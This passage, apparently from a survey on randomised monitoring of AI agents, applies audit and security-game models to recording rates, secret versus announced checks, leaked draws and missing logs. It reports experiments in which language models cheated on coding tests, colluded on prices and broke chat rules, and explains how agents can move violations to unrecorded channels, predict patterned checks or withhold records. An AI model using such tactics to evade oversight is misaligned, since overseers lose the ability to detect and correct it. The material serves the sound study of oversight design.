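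Each possible report works like a channel. A false report is worth its payment minus the expected penalty, and this value has the same form as *g* − *yP*. People can also report honestly, which pays some more than others. If the best lie is worth *u*, people will lie when their honest report pays less than *u* and tell the truth when it pays more.

In one of the paper's examples, half the population is entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2. An audit costs 1, and the penalty for falsely claiming the higher payment is 4. If the agency audits a share *p* of the higher claims, a false claim pays 2 − 4*p* on average, which equals the honest payment of 1 when *p* is one-quarter. If the rate is just above one-quarter, everyone is honest and the agency's payoff is about 1.875. At exactly one-quarter, people entitled to 1 do equally well by lying, and if they all lie, the agency's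 payoff is 0.25.

The agency therefore has no exact best rate. It can always improve on a rate above one-quarter by moving closer to one-quarter, but it must not reach that limit. So Das and colleagues look for near-optimal rates, whose results can be as close to the best possible as the agency wants.

The method tries every combination of who will be honest and which false report everyone else will make. For each combination, it sets the rates so that the chosen lie is slightly more attractive than any other, then calculates the agency's payoff. With *m* possible reports, there are about *m*² combinations, which a computer can check quickly. The agency thus chooses which lie to tolerate, much as the company steered its agent towards e-mail.

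Das and colleagues also consider an agency with a fixed audit budget. If the budget is very small, the best policy is to spend all of it on the claim with the highest payment, as the company did with its first 0.2. If the agency only wants to minimise the largest gain from lying, it again reduces the gains from the most attractive lies together, a method known as "water-filling".

An agency that pays for each audit doesn't benefit from waiting to see the reports before it sets the rates. This holds for large populations in which penalties don't rise proportionally faster than payments.

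Heavier penalties never hurt the agency in this model, but they hurt the company in the previous example. The agency collects the penalties, so it can double them, halve its audits and still receive the same amount from liars. The company gains from catching violations early, not from fines, so halving its reviews would halve that benefit.

The model also assumes that an audit always detects a lie, that the penalty is at least as large as the payment, and that the agency can audit any report. Its near-optimal rates therefore offer no protection against a channel that cannot be recorded. Das and colleagues leave unreliable audits and small groups of agents to future work.

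### When the overseer misjudges a gain

The company sets its recording rates using estimates of what the agent gains on each route. Suppose it thinks a violation by chat is worth 2 to the agent, but the true value is 7 because staff have begun sharing passwords there. With rates of 0.35, 0.15 and 0, the agent uses chat and gets 7 instead of the 3 the company expected. If the company had known the true value, it would have chosen rates of about 0.283, 0.083 and 0.133, and the agent would have got about 4.33.

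Small mistakes about the gain from an uncovered channel do no harm. If the gain from chat were 3 instead of 2, the agent would still get no more than 3. Every point of gain above 3 would go to the agent, because the company doesn't record chat.

The company can guard against a chat gain of 7 by using the rates for that gain. If the gain is 2, the agent then gets 4.33 instead of 3, an increase of 1.33. If the gain is 7, the agent gets 2.67 less than it would under the rates for a gain of 2. The precaution lowers what the agent gets on average if the chance that the gain is 7 exceeds one-third.

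An overseer can also allow for several possible sets of gains at once, but Korzhyk and colleagues warn that the exact methods they knew were practical only for small games. As with a single channel, it is simpler to use the highest plausible gain for each channel. The agent's payoff then can't exceed the calculated *u* unless one of those estimates is too low.

The relevant quantity in any of these estimates is the agent's gain over its best honest option. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's example, a loan applicant who falls short can earn a credential (cost 0.6), inflate their reported income (cost 0.3) or overstate their assets (cost 0.2). Being caught adds a cost of 2. When the lender checks 5% of each type of claim, overstating assets has the lowest expected cost, 0.3. When it checks 40%, the applicant earns the credential, because both lies have an expected cost of at least 1.

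The lender doesn't need to check as much as 40%. Compared with earning the credential, inflating income saves the applicant 0.3 and overstating assets saves 0.4, so checking rates of 15% and 20% would be enough. If the credential cost only 0.4 to earn, those rates would fall to 5% and 10%. Lowering the cost of earning the credential can therefore greatly reduce the auditing needed.

### When the agent can use several channels

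Equalising payoffs works well against an agent that commits one violation. But if the agent can commit one violation a day on each of the company's three recordable routes, then at recording rates of 0.35, 0.15 and 0 it commits all three and gains 3 + 3 + 2 = 8.

Each 0.1 of budget reduces the agent's total gain by 2 on any route, so the total stays at 8 however the company divides its budget, provided it doesn't record any route above the deterrence rate. The number of violations, however, depends on the division. If the company puts just over 0.4 on e-mail and chat, it deters violations on both, and the agent uses only uploads. If it puts just over 0.5 on uploads, it deters violations there but leaves the other two routes open.

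Against this agent, the company should find the small amount of extra money needed to protect uploads if one violation by upload does more damage than one by e-mail and one by chat together. Otherwise it should protect e-mail and chat. Equalizing the payoffs across the three channels would not deter the agent on any of them.

Korzhyk and colleagues give an example in which allowing a second attack changes which target the defender should guard. The defender has one guard and two targets. An attacker who can strike only once will always choose the first target because it is so attractive, so the guard belongs there. If the attacker can strike both, the guard should protect the second target instead, where it prevents more damage.

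An unrecordable channel also limits the overseer less when the agent doesn't stop at one violation. The agent will certainly use the scripts, but it can still use the other routes, so recording those routes remains worthwhile. An overseer who doesn't know whether the agent will stop at one violation should be slow to cut recording elsewhere just because one channel can't be recorded.

Some agents choose where to be careful rather than which violation to commit. In Burnat and Davidson (2026), *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, an AI developer divides its safety work among three types of harm. The auditor sees only statistics with random noise added to protect people's privacy, and chooses how precise each statistic should be and how closely to follow it up. The auditor gives the first type of harm three times as much weight as either of the others.

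When the auditor treats all three types of harm equally, the developer does the same amount of work on each. When the auditor gives the first type 60% of its follow-up work and 80% of its precision, the developer roughly doubles its work there and cuts its work on the other two by nearly three-quarters. The remaining harm, weighted by importance, falls by about 5%. This supports giving priority to serious harms, but the benefit is small because the developer neglects the others. Burnat and Davidson also show with a counterexample that dividing an audit in proportion to harm is not always best.

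### When agents differ or act from habit

If many agents have different gains, the overseer may care more about how many agents it deters than about the largest gain. With a penalty of 20, raising the recording rate on a channel by 0.01 deters agents whose gains are up to 0.2 above the current cutoff. If 30 agents are in that range on e-mail and only five on uploads, the next review should go to e-mail, even though uploads offer larger gains. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti derive a general rule of this type. They add that some cheating will often remain even under the best policy, so its presence doesn't mean the audits have failed.

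The calculation is much harder when agents have overlapping sets of channels. Suppose one contractor can use e-mail or uploads, and another can use uploads or chat. Covering uploads alone deters neither, because each can use its other channel. An overseer with a fixed inspection limit must find the set of channels that fully covers the most contractors. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that this is as hard as a well-known problem for which nobody has a fast general method. The overseer's problem becomes manageable if the overseer pays for each inspection instead of facing a fixed limit.

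Other agents don't calculate at all, such as an employee who breaks a rule by chat out of habit. The company will never catch that employee if its recording rate for chat is zero. A rate of 2% would catch about 20 out of 1,000 such violations and leave 0.48 for the other two routes. A calculating agent's payoff would rise only from 3 to 3.2. That small increase is worth accepting to catch some careless violations and learn whether chat has become more dangerous than the company thought.

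### Unequal costs and specialised reviewers

Channels rarely take the same effort to cover. If covering channel *i* completely takes *cᵢ* units of the budget, the sum of all the *cᵢyᵢ* must stay within *B*. If uploads take twice as long to review as e-mails, the company's best rates are about 0.233 for uploads and 0.033 for e-mail, and the agent gets 5.33 instead of 3.

Because uploads are expensive to review, the company now spends 93% of its budget on them, up from 70%, to keep the two payoffs equal. An overseer who maximized reviews per dollar would instead move money away from uploads and leave the agent its most profitable route. Research on supervising AI agents with a fixed number of audits has the same structure. One example is the audit scheduler in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which has a limited budget per cycle, checks of unequal cost and random assignment.

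Reviewers may also be unable to cover every channel. Blocki and colleagues' 2014 paper gives examples such as managers who audit only their own staff and specialists who check only finance or only privacy. Suppose the company's budget of 0.5 consists of two part-time reviewers, each able to cover a quarter of one channel. If one can review only uploads and the other only e-mail and chat, the rate on uploads can't exceed 0.25, and the agent gets 5 from uploads. The second reviewer needs to cover only 0.05 of e-mail to reduce the agent's payoff there to 5 as well. The remaining 0.2 doesn't reduce the agent's best payoff.

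Training the second reviewer to handle uploads would bring the agent's payoff back down to 3 without hiring anybody. To see whether a set of rates is possible, an overseer can check that the rates in each group of channels add up to no more than the combined capacity of the reviewers who can cover any channel in the group. Blocki and colleagues proved that rates that pass this test for every group can always be turned into a schedule.

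Fast methods don't always account for these restrictions. ORIGAMI, a program from 2009, can divide coverage among a million targets, but its rates may be impossible to carry out when reviewers are specialised. Blocki and colleagues propose a slower method that always produces workable rates. They suggest reducing the computation by grouping similar targets, so that a hospital might have one audit rate for celebrities' records and another for everyone else's. A simulation by Das and colleagues suggests that grouping sacrifices little. When they divided a population into between 2 and 200 types, the results improved quickly at first and hardly changed once the division was moderately fine.

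## What the agent may know about coverage

The recording rates in the last section suit an agent that knows the rates but not the draw. An overseer can partly control what the agent knows by publishing the draw, only the rates, or neither. It then has to stop the agent from working out anything left unpublished.

### Announcing where the checks will be

In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) compares pupils facing an exam to drivers who might speed. Telling pupils exactly what the exam will cover is like telling drivers which stretches of road the police will watch. Drivers then have a strong incentive to obey the speed limit on a small part of the road and none on the rest.

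Suppose the police can watch ten of a road's 100 stretches. A driver gains 5 by speeding on a stretch, and the fine is 30. If the police choose the ten stretches in secret, the average fine is 3 per stretch, which is less than the gain, so the driver speeds everywhere. If the police announce the ten, the driver slows down on those and speeds on the other 90. With a fine of 60, secrecy prevents more speeding than announcing does, because the average fine rises to 6 per stretch and the driver slows down everywhere.

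| Fine | Average fine per stretch if patrols are secret | Stretches without speeding, secret patrols | Stretches without speeding, announced patrols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| 60 | 6 | 100 | 10 |

Secrecy becomes the better policy once the fine exceeds 50, because the deterrence rate *g*/*P* then falls below the recording rate of 0.1. Lazear concludes that pupils who find learning hard should know exactly what the exam requires, because a small chance of a question on any given topic would not be enough to make them study it.

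With the lighter fine, the police can do better than either policy by announcing a zone but keeping secret which stretches within it they will watch. If they announce that they will watch ten of 59 named stretches, the expected fine for speeding on any one of them is 30 × 10/59, or about 5.08. The driver then slows down on all 59 stretches instead of ten.

### Acts that can move

Announcing where police will patrol doesn't make a driver speed more on other roads, because the driver already gains from speeding there. But an agent that wants to leak one file can use any channel that will carry it. Suppose the agent has ten such channels and gains 5 from the leak, and the overseer can record only one channel. If the overseer announces which one, the agent uses another and keeps the whole gain.

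If the overseer keeps its choice of channel secret, the leak is worth 5 − 3 = 2 to the agent when the penalty is 30. The agent still leaks the file, but the overseer catches it one time in ten. When the penalty is 60, the leak is worth 5 − 6 = −1, so the agent complies. Secrecy is therefore better than announcing the recorded channel at both penalties. An announcement would deter this agent only if switching to another channel reduced its payoff by more than 5.

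Announcements therefore suit acts that can happen in only one place. A company can safely announce that it reviews every change to its payroll, because an employee who wants to raise their own salary has to change the payroll. It should not announce which of its four outgoing routes it will record tomorrow.

Drunk drivers can also avoid a checkpoint by taking another road. In an experiment in Rajasthan, India, the police varied the frequency and location of checkpoints at random and did not officially announce them. Chicago Policy Review's *Drunk Drivers* reports that this made alternative routes less useful to drivers, and that night-time accidents fell by 17% and deaths by 25%.

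*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) uses data from a randomised drunk-driving crackdown in India to study how quickly offenders learn where enforcement is. If learning takes time, the police can concentrate on the most productive location until offenders learn to avoid it. An overseer of AI agents may have less time, because agents that exchange messages, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, can learn from one another's experience.

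### Crackdowns on one group

Concentrating checks on one group can be worthwhile even if its members are no more likely to offend than anyone else. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) explain this in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* with a population of 100 citizens. Half would never commit a crime, and the other half would commit one unless they were certain to be caught. The police can't tell them apart and can check only 50 people.

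If the police choose the 50 at random, everyone has a one-half chance of a check, and all 50 potential offenders commit a crime. Now suppose half the citizens have brown eyes and half have blue, eye colour has nothing to do with crime, and the police announce that they will check every brown-eyed citizen and nobody else. No brown-eyed citizen offends, but the 25 blue-eyed potential offenders do. The crime rate falls from 50% to 25% without any extra checks.

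Eeckhout and colleagues prove that, whatever the mix of gains in the population, the police never need more than two groups to minimise crime, and sometimes one is best. Suppose a company can make 11 checks on 100 employees and the penalty is 20. Eighty employees would gain 2 from a violation and 20 would gain 10. Spreading the checks evenly gives each employee an expected penalty of 2.2, which deters the 80. Deterring the other 20 takes a rate above one-half. The company could achieve that rate for only 21 employees, and if it did, the remaining 79 would violate.

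A crackdown also works only if people can't easily leave the group, which is why the example uses eye colour. Groups defined by time and place are easier to leave.

In the model of Eeckhout and colleagues, everyone knows the true chance of a check, so the crackdown keeps working when people learn the odds. Some criminologists have instead defended crackdowns as a bluff, in which a show of force leads offenders to overestimate the risk after the police have gone.

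Eeckhout and colleagues applied the model to radar speed controls in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders between 2000 and 2003. The data cover 6.5 million cars and 206,146 speeding tickets. The police planned their announcements at least a month ahead and rotated the announced controls fairly mechanically among roads and times. The timing did not appear to depend on how much people tended to speed, so the researchers could estimate deterrence by comparing drivers on announced roads with drivers elsewhere. Using estimates of the value of a life, they concluded that the benefit of slightly more enforcement was close to its cost.

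A company could make the same comparison between teams, but displacement would distort it. Suppose two teams each commit 20 violations a month, and the company announces extra checks on one of them. If ten violations move from the checked team to the other, the counts become 10 and 30. The checks would appear to have prevented 20 violations, although the total is still 40.

### Publishing the rates

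An overseer can publish its recording rates without revealing which channels were drawn for recording. In games generally, letting an opponent see such probabilities can greatly change a player's payoff. In one small game described by Korzhyk and colleagues, a player who commits to choosing each of two moves half the time gets 2.5 if the opponent sees those probabilities. The same player gets 1 if both move without seeing anything.

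In most security games with a single attack, the defender's best coverage rates are the same whether or not the attacker can see them. This always holds if a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any part of it. Log review will usually meet this condition, since a reviewer who can check e-mail and chat can also check e-mail alone, but software that can only record the two together would not.

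Korzhyk and colleagues also tested randomly generated games that did not meet the condition. The best rates to commit to were still nearly always equilibrium rates against an attacker who did not observe them. When the attacker could strike several targets, the best rates to commit to differed from the equilibrium rates in a relatively large number of games.

Publishing the rates can also prevent misunderstandings. An agent that knows the rates can find its best move from its own gains and penalties, without guessing what the overseer wants. Publishing helps when the rates are high enough to deter the agent. In the earlier example, however, the company could record only 35% of uploads, which left the agent a gain of 3. An agent that expected a rate of 60% would comply, but it would stop once the company published the true rate.

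### Drawing without a pattern

An agent that doesn't see the draw may be able to predict it. The company in the first example draws two of its four routes every morning, and there are six possible pairs. If it uses the six pairs in a fixed order, it still records each route on half of all days, but an agent that knows the order can predict every draw.

A weaker pattern can also help the agent. Suppose the company draws at random but never uses the same pair two days running, perhaps because a repeat looks careless. If it recorded e-mail and chat yesterday, five pairs remain. Two of them include e-mail and three include uploads, so an agent that knows yesterday's draw faces a rate of 0.4 on e-mail and 0.6 on uploads. If the deterrence rate is 0.45, a violation by e-mail is now worthwhile for the agent, although the long-run rate is still 0.5. The company should allow repeats, even though it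 will sometimes record e-mail for several days in a row.

### When part of the draw leaks

Suppose the draw has no pattern but the agent can see one part of it. In the four-target example from Xu and colleagues, the defender has two guards. At targets 1 and 2, the defender gains 1 for catching an attacker and loses 2 if an attack succeeds. At targets 3 and 4, the defender gains 2 for catching an attacker and loses 1 if an attack succeeds. The game is zero-sum.

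With no leak, guarding the targets at the rates given earlier (2/3 for each of the first two and 1/3 for each of the others) gives the defender an average payoff of 0. Now suppose the attacker can see whether target 1 has a guard before choosing where to strike. The table compares three ways to place the guards.

| | Two fixed pairs | All six pairs | Target 1 always guarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards at 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 10/27 | 5/9 |
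| Guards at 1 and 3 | 0 | 4/27 | 2/9 |
| Guards at 1 and 4 | 0 | 4/27 | 2/9 |
| Guards at 2 and 3 | 0 | 4/27 | 0 |
| Guards at 2 and 4 | 0 | 4/27 | 0 |
| Guards at 3 and 4 | 1/3 | 1/27 | 0 |
| Defender's payoff without a leak | 0 | 0 | −1/3 |
| Defender's payoff with the leak | −4/3 | −8/9 | −1/3 |

Under the first plan, an attacker who sees a guard at target 1 knows that the other guard is at target 2. The attacker then strikes target 3 or 4 without risk, and the defender loses 1. This happens two-thirds of the time. The rest of the time, target 1 has no guard, so the attacker strikes there and the defender loses 2. The defender's average payoff is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × (−2) = −4/3.

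The second plan covers each target at the same rate as the first, but the attacker learns much less from a guard at target 1. When target 1 has a guard, the second guard is at target 2 with probability 5/9 and at targets 3 and 4 with probability 2/9 each. The defender then loses only 1/3 on average, whichever of these three targets the attacker chooses. The defender still loses 2 when target 1 has no guard, so its overall average payoff is −8/9.

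The third plan always puts a guard at target 1, so the attacker learns nothing by looking there. That leaves one guard for the other three targets, and the defender loses 1/3 on average with or without the leak. Xu and colleagues show that no plan does better when the leak is certain.

The first two plans show why average rates are not enough to describe a plan once there is a leak. Without a leak, the attacker cares only about how likely each target is to have a guard, but a leak makes it also matter how likely target 2 is to have a guard when target 1 has one. That probability is 1 under the first plan and 5/9 under the second, although target 2 has a guard two-thirds of the time under both. The overseer therefore has to specify how often it covers each pair of channels together.

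The best plan is much harder to find as a result. Xu and colleagues proved that a central step in the calculation is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast for every large case. The step is manageable if only a few targets can leak, but each extra target roughly doubles the work.

An overseer who only suspects a leak can choose between the second and third plans by comparing their average payoffs. If the leak happens with probability *q*, the second plan's average payoff is −8*q*/9 and the third's is −1/3, so the second is better when *q* is below 3/8.

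A company that can vary how much it records can instead draw each channel independently, keeping the same average rates. The agent then learns nothing about the other channels from a leak about channel 1. The average payoff with the leak is −2/3, better than the −8/9 of the second plan, but the company would have to record more than two channels on about 30% of days. It can avoid the leak altogether by making the draw after the log has closed, as recommended earlier.

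### Seeing the sensors or only the odds

A leak can also reveal the whole draw. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies an intruder crossing a network on which the defender has placed sensors. In its simplest example, two routes each lead to a different target, and the defender has one perfect sensor. An undetected intrusion is worth 3 to the intruder and −1 to the defender. A detected intrusion is worth −1 to the intruder and 1 to the defender.

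| What the intruder knows | Routes used | Intruder's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the sensor is | The one without it | 3 | −1 |
| Only that each route has it half the time | Both | 2 | 0 |

Hiding the sensor improves the defender's payoff by 1. It also raises the number of intrusions from one to two, because an intruder who doesn't know which route has the sensor does best by using both. The sensor always catches one of the two. A defender who counted only attempted intrusions would wrongly conclude that hiding the sensor had made things worse.

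When an intruder has to pass more than one checkpoint, the chance of getting through depends on how often each has a sensor and also on how the sensors' schedules overlap. Suppose a route has two checkpoints, and each has a perfect sensor on half of all days. If both sensors are always present on the same days, the intruder gets through half the time. If the defender schedules them independently, that falls to a quarter. If exactly one sensor is present each day, the intruder never gets through.

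The same reasoning applies to a violation that takes two steps, such as opening a customer file and then e-mailing it. A company that records one of the two steps every day will have a trace of every such violation, while one that records both steps on half the days will have a trace of only half. This works only if a reviewer can recognise the violation from either step alone; otherwise, the company should record both together.

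Hiding the draw also makes the intruder's planning harder. Lin and colleagues show that an intruder who sees the sensors can find the safest route with a standard shortest-path method, while one who knows only the probabilities faces an NP-hard problem. This offers little protection on a small network, where the intruder can check every route.

The defender's problem is NP-hard in both cases, so Lin and colleagues propose approximate methods. On networks small enough to solve exactly, their fixed placements were on average 3.64% worse than the best ones. For random placements whose probabilities the intruder knows, the defender's payoff differed from the exact solution by an average of 0.433%. These figures measure how well the methods solve the model, not how many real intruders the sensors would catch.

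### Telling language models that someone is watching

Several experiments have tested how language models respond to a notice about monitoring. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) reports the largest effect. Ghosh gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 coding tasks with a test that contradicted the instructions. A program that followed the instructions could not pass the test, so every pass involved cheating. Ghosh then repeated the 60 tasks with one sentence added to the model's instructions.

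| Added sentence | Tasks on which the model cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript | 8 of 60 |
| A person will review the work | 6 of 60 |
| The session is recorded | 6 of 60 |
| Do not special-case tests to make them pass | 1 of 60 |

The notices did not appear to reduce honest work. The model solved 29 of 30 ordinary tasks without a notice and 28 or 29 with one, depending on the notice, although a sample this small would reveal only a large drop.

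The sentence that worked best didn't mention an observer. The model may therefore have taken the monitoring notices as a reminder that cheating was forbidden rather than as information about the chance of being caught. This would fit Okamoto and colleagues' earlier finding that some models obeyed a plain command more reliably than a rule with a fine attached. An overseer who can say what is forbidden should do so, whatever else they announce.

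The timing of a notice also matters, because one that appears after the first failed test would come too late for some cheats. In Ghosh's main study, 16 of 55 cheats were already in the model's first attempt, before it had run any tests.

Ghosh also tested whether the remaining cheating would move to an unrecorded channel. The instructions said that the session was recorded but offered a private tool that was falsely described as "not recorded or reviewed". The model cheated on four of 60 tasks, compared with six when it had the recording notice but no private tool, and 24 when it had neither. It used the private tool in seven sessions, mainly as a scratchpad and never to write a cheat.

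This is good evidence that the tool did not restore cheating to its original level. The study had a 95% chance of detecting a shift that large, but only a 41% chance of detecting a shift half that size. The model also had little to gain from the private tool, because the cheat would still be visible in the program it handed in. An agent sending out a file would have more reason to use an unrecorded route.

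### Weaker and contrary results

In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, Riemer and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a small DeepSeek model set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. They measured collusion on a scale where 0 is the profit under full competition and 1 is the profit of a monopoly. Some of the models read that the government was monitoring their behaviour, their thoughts or both.

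| Notice | Collusion, with 95% interval | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.442 ± 0.136 | $1.67 |
| Behaviour monitored | 0.278 ± 0.179 | $1.62 |
| Thoughts monitored | 0.439 ± 0.232 | $1.72 |
| Both monitored | 0.278 ± 0.148 | $1.57 |

Telling the models that the government was monitoring their behaviour seems to have reduced collusion by more than a third, but the intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. Telling them only that it was monitoring their thoughts had no visible effect. The model had 7 billion parameters, and larger models may respond differently. When Riemer and colleagues told it to avoid collusion, its average price rose to $1.90, while the same instruction brought GPT-5.4's price almost exactly to the competitive level.

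A notice of monitoring can increase the behaviour it is meant to prevent. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, placed 1,260 agents from seven models in teams with a shared chat and forbade them to discuss their tasks there. They told half the agents that a human auditor reviewed the chat. Of those agents, 6.3% broke the rule, compared with 3.2% of the others.

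Most of the messages pointed out that a test contradicted the instructions, and 12 were addressed to the team lead, so some agents may have treated the notice as a sign that a person would read their reports. If so, the increase was partly a rise in honest reporting, and an overseer who counted forbidden messages without reading them would have missed this.

The notice mentioned only the chat, but agents that received it also cheated slightly less on their coding tasks. When a teammate had admitted to cheating, for example, the cheating rate was 62.4% with the notice and 70.0% without it. Ozer and colleagues treat this result as exploratory.

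The debate experiment by Covas and Hidalgo Toledo, described earlier, also included 20 debates in which the debaters were told that nobody was watching. In these debates, the variety of the debaters' vocabulary grew by 20.6%, which was not significantly less than when researchers were observing. The only significant difference, about one standard deviation, was between the debates observed by researchers and those for an audience that was not monitoring them.

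Covas and Hidalgo Toledo also suggest that human observers have a stronger effect than automated ones. They base this on vocabulary growth of 22.2% under an AI auditor, but that figure did not differ significantly from any of the others. Ghosh's results don't establish a difference either, with eight cheats under an AI reviewer and six under a person.

### Being told and finding out

All these experiments changed what the models read about monitoring. None tested what a model would conclude from its own experience, which matters most for an agent that looks for gaps in coverage.

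*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) points out that telling a person about monitoring, unlike saying nothing, gives them a specific claim to believe or doubt. They may become more candid or more guarded depending on how much they trust it. Experiments that tell a model it is unobserved have the same problem. The model may not believe the statement, and the statement may make it think about observation when it otherwise would not have. Ghosh's model may have avoided cheating through the private tool because it doubted that the tool was private, because it had no use for it, or because the notice had reminded it of the rules.

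In a better test, the experimenter would not tell the agent anything about monitoring. The experimenter would penalise violations on only some channels, let the agent work for long enough to notice, and measure whether its violations moved to the other channels. This would require a hidden record of the unpenalised channels, since otherwise an agent that moved its violations there would appear to be complying.

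Companies that use false statements in such tests should keep the tests separate from ordinary work. If agents or their users discover that a channel described as unrecorded was recorded, they have less reason to believe a later statement that a channel is recorded.

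## Deciding what a missing record means

An agent that knows a channel is recorded may be able to influence the record. A police officer can leave a camera off, and a contractor can fail to hand over a log. The overseer must then decide whether an accident or the agent caused the gap in the record.

### Why silence should look bad

Two papers from 1981 argue that a seller gains nothing by withholding information about a product. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a box that can hold up to 100 apples. If the label gives no number, buyers can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". For the same reason, buyers can take "at least six" to mean exactly six. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves that a salesman reveals everything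 that matters to buyers if they assume the worst about anything he leaves out.

The same reasoning applies to logs. Suppose contractors commit between zero and four violations a month, with each number equally common, and each contractor can show its log or withhold it. If they all withheld their logs, the overseer would assume two violations each. Contractors with zero or one would do better by showing their logs. The rest would then average three violations, so those with two would show theirs as well. That would leave an average of 3.5, so those with three would also show theirs. Only contractors with four violations have no reason to show their logs, so the overseer can infer four violations from a missing log.

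The argument needs five premises, and each can fail.

| Premise | Why the argument needs it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The log exists, and the overseer knows it | Otherwise there may be nothing to show | A disk fault destroyed the log |
| Showing the log is free | Otherwise a contractor with a fairly good log may not bother | The log contains another client's secrets |
| A log cannot be false | Otherwise contractors with bad logs would show invented ones | The contractor can edit entries |
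| The overseer knows what the contractor wants it to believe | Otherwise it cannot tell what the contractor would hide | A security tester may want to show many break-ins |
| The overseer draws the right conclusion from silence | Otherwise silence does the contractor no harm | The overseer assumes that silent contractors are average |

If showing a log hurts a contractor as much as 1.2 extra violations would, contractors with three violations keep quiet too, because coming forward improves their standing by the equivalent of at most one violation. However, *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that everyone may still disclose if disastrous results are common enough, because being taken for a disaster hurts more than disclosing does.

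### When accidents destroy records

The first premise is usually the weakest for logs. Milgrom acknowledges that the model lets the buyer verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". An overseer can rarely verify such a statement, because recorders break and connections fail.

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) asks why managers withhold information whose release would not hurt their firm's earnings. One answer, restated in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015), is that a seller with no news cannot prove they have none, so a seller with bad news can pass for one with no news. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) finds the same failure to disclose in several later models with other kinds of evidence.

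A small model shows how much an accident rate can hide. Suppose each contractor's log would earn a score from 0 to 100, with all scores equally likely, and accidents destroy a share *q* of the logs. The overseer cannot tell a destroyed log from a withheld one, so it gives every missing log the same score, *t*. Contractors whose logs would score less than *t* withhold them. The overseer's score is accurate if *t* equals the average of the missing logs. Destroyed logs average 50 and withheld ones average *t*/2, which leads to:

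*t* = 100√*q* / (1 + √*q*)

| Logs destroyed by accident | Logs that contractors withhold | Share of all logs missing | Share of missing logs that were withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0% | None |
| 1% | Those scoring below 9 | 10% | 90% |
| 5% | Those scoring below 18 | 22% | 78% |
| 10% | Those scoring below 24 | 32% | 68% |

If only 1% of logs are lost by accident, contractors with the worst 9% of scores can hide theirs. A loss rate of 10% is plausible for AI agents, since about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts of the July 2026 incident.

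Rappoport (2025) proves a general version of this pattern in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*. The more evidence an overseer expects an agent to have, the less favorably the overseer responds to anything the agent shows or omits. The agent therefore always prefers to be thought to have less evidence. Contractors benefit from a reputation for unreliable recorders, so the overseer should measure the failure rate independently instead of relying on what they report.

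### How suspicious a gap is

Suppose 1% of agents commit a violation. Of these violators, 90% leave a gap in the record, and 5% of the other agents have a gap by accident. Out of 10,000 agents, 100 are violators, and 90 of them have gaps. Of the 9,900 others, 495 have gaps. The chance that an agent with a gap is a violator is therefore 90/585, or about 15%.

If accidents were twice as common, 990 honest agents would have gaps and the chance would fall to 8%.

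| Accidental gaps among honest agents | Chance that an agent with a gap is a violator |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% |
| 1% | 48% |
| 5% | 15% |
| 10% | 8% |

The violators behave identically in every row, so a gap is stronger evidence of a violation in the first row only because the recorder is more reliable there. A 15% chance of a violation justifies an inquiry, but an overseer who treated the gap as proof would be wrong more than five times out of six.

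Repeated gaps are much stronger evidence of a violation than a single gap. If accidental gaps are independent and occur at a rate of 5%, and violators break the rules in both of two periods, an agent with gaps in both periods has about a 77% chance of being a violator. This figure would be far too high if some honest agents had faulty recorders, because their gaps would also cluster. Checking the recorder after the first gap helps rule this out.

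A complete record is reassuring even when accidents are common. With a 5% accident rate, only ten of the 9,415 agents with complete records are violators, or about 0.1%. This assumes that a reviewer would recognise the violation in the record.

### How people respond to missing information

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the disclosure argument with a simple game in which a sender had private information and could reveal it to a receiver. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

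Overseers seldom get such feedback, because they rarely find out what a missing record contained. A company could recover missing records where possible and tell its reviewers what was in them. It could also have reviewers work from a calculated figure such as the 15% above instead of their own impressions.

If the overseer scores missing logs too generously, more logs will also go missing. In the model with scores from 0 to 100 and a 5% accident rate, the accurate score for a missing log is 18. If the overseer gives it 30, contractors withhold every log that would score less than 30, and the share of missing logs rises from 22% to about 34%.

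An agent that chooses which records to hand over may leave no visible gap. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, ran an experiment in which senders could show at most one or three pieces of evidence, and had either exactly that many to choose from, or 10, or 50. When senders had no spare pieces, they often concealed bad ones. When they had 10 or 50, they showed as many as they were allowed but picked the most favourable.

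Receivers became more suspicious as senders had more evidence to choose from, but not suspicious enough. They were too optimistic about concealed and selected evidence by similar amounts, but selection distorted their judgments more overall because it was far more common. Farina and colleagues add that requiring senders to show a fixed number of pieces achieves little when they have many to choose from.

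The remedy is for the overseer to choose the records itself. Suppose an agent has 50 sessions, ten of which contain violations, and the overseer will read three. If the agent picks them, all three will be clean, but if the overseer picks them at random, it has about a 50% chance of reading at least one with a violation.

### Setting a penalty for gaps

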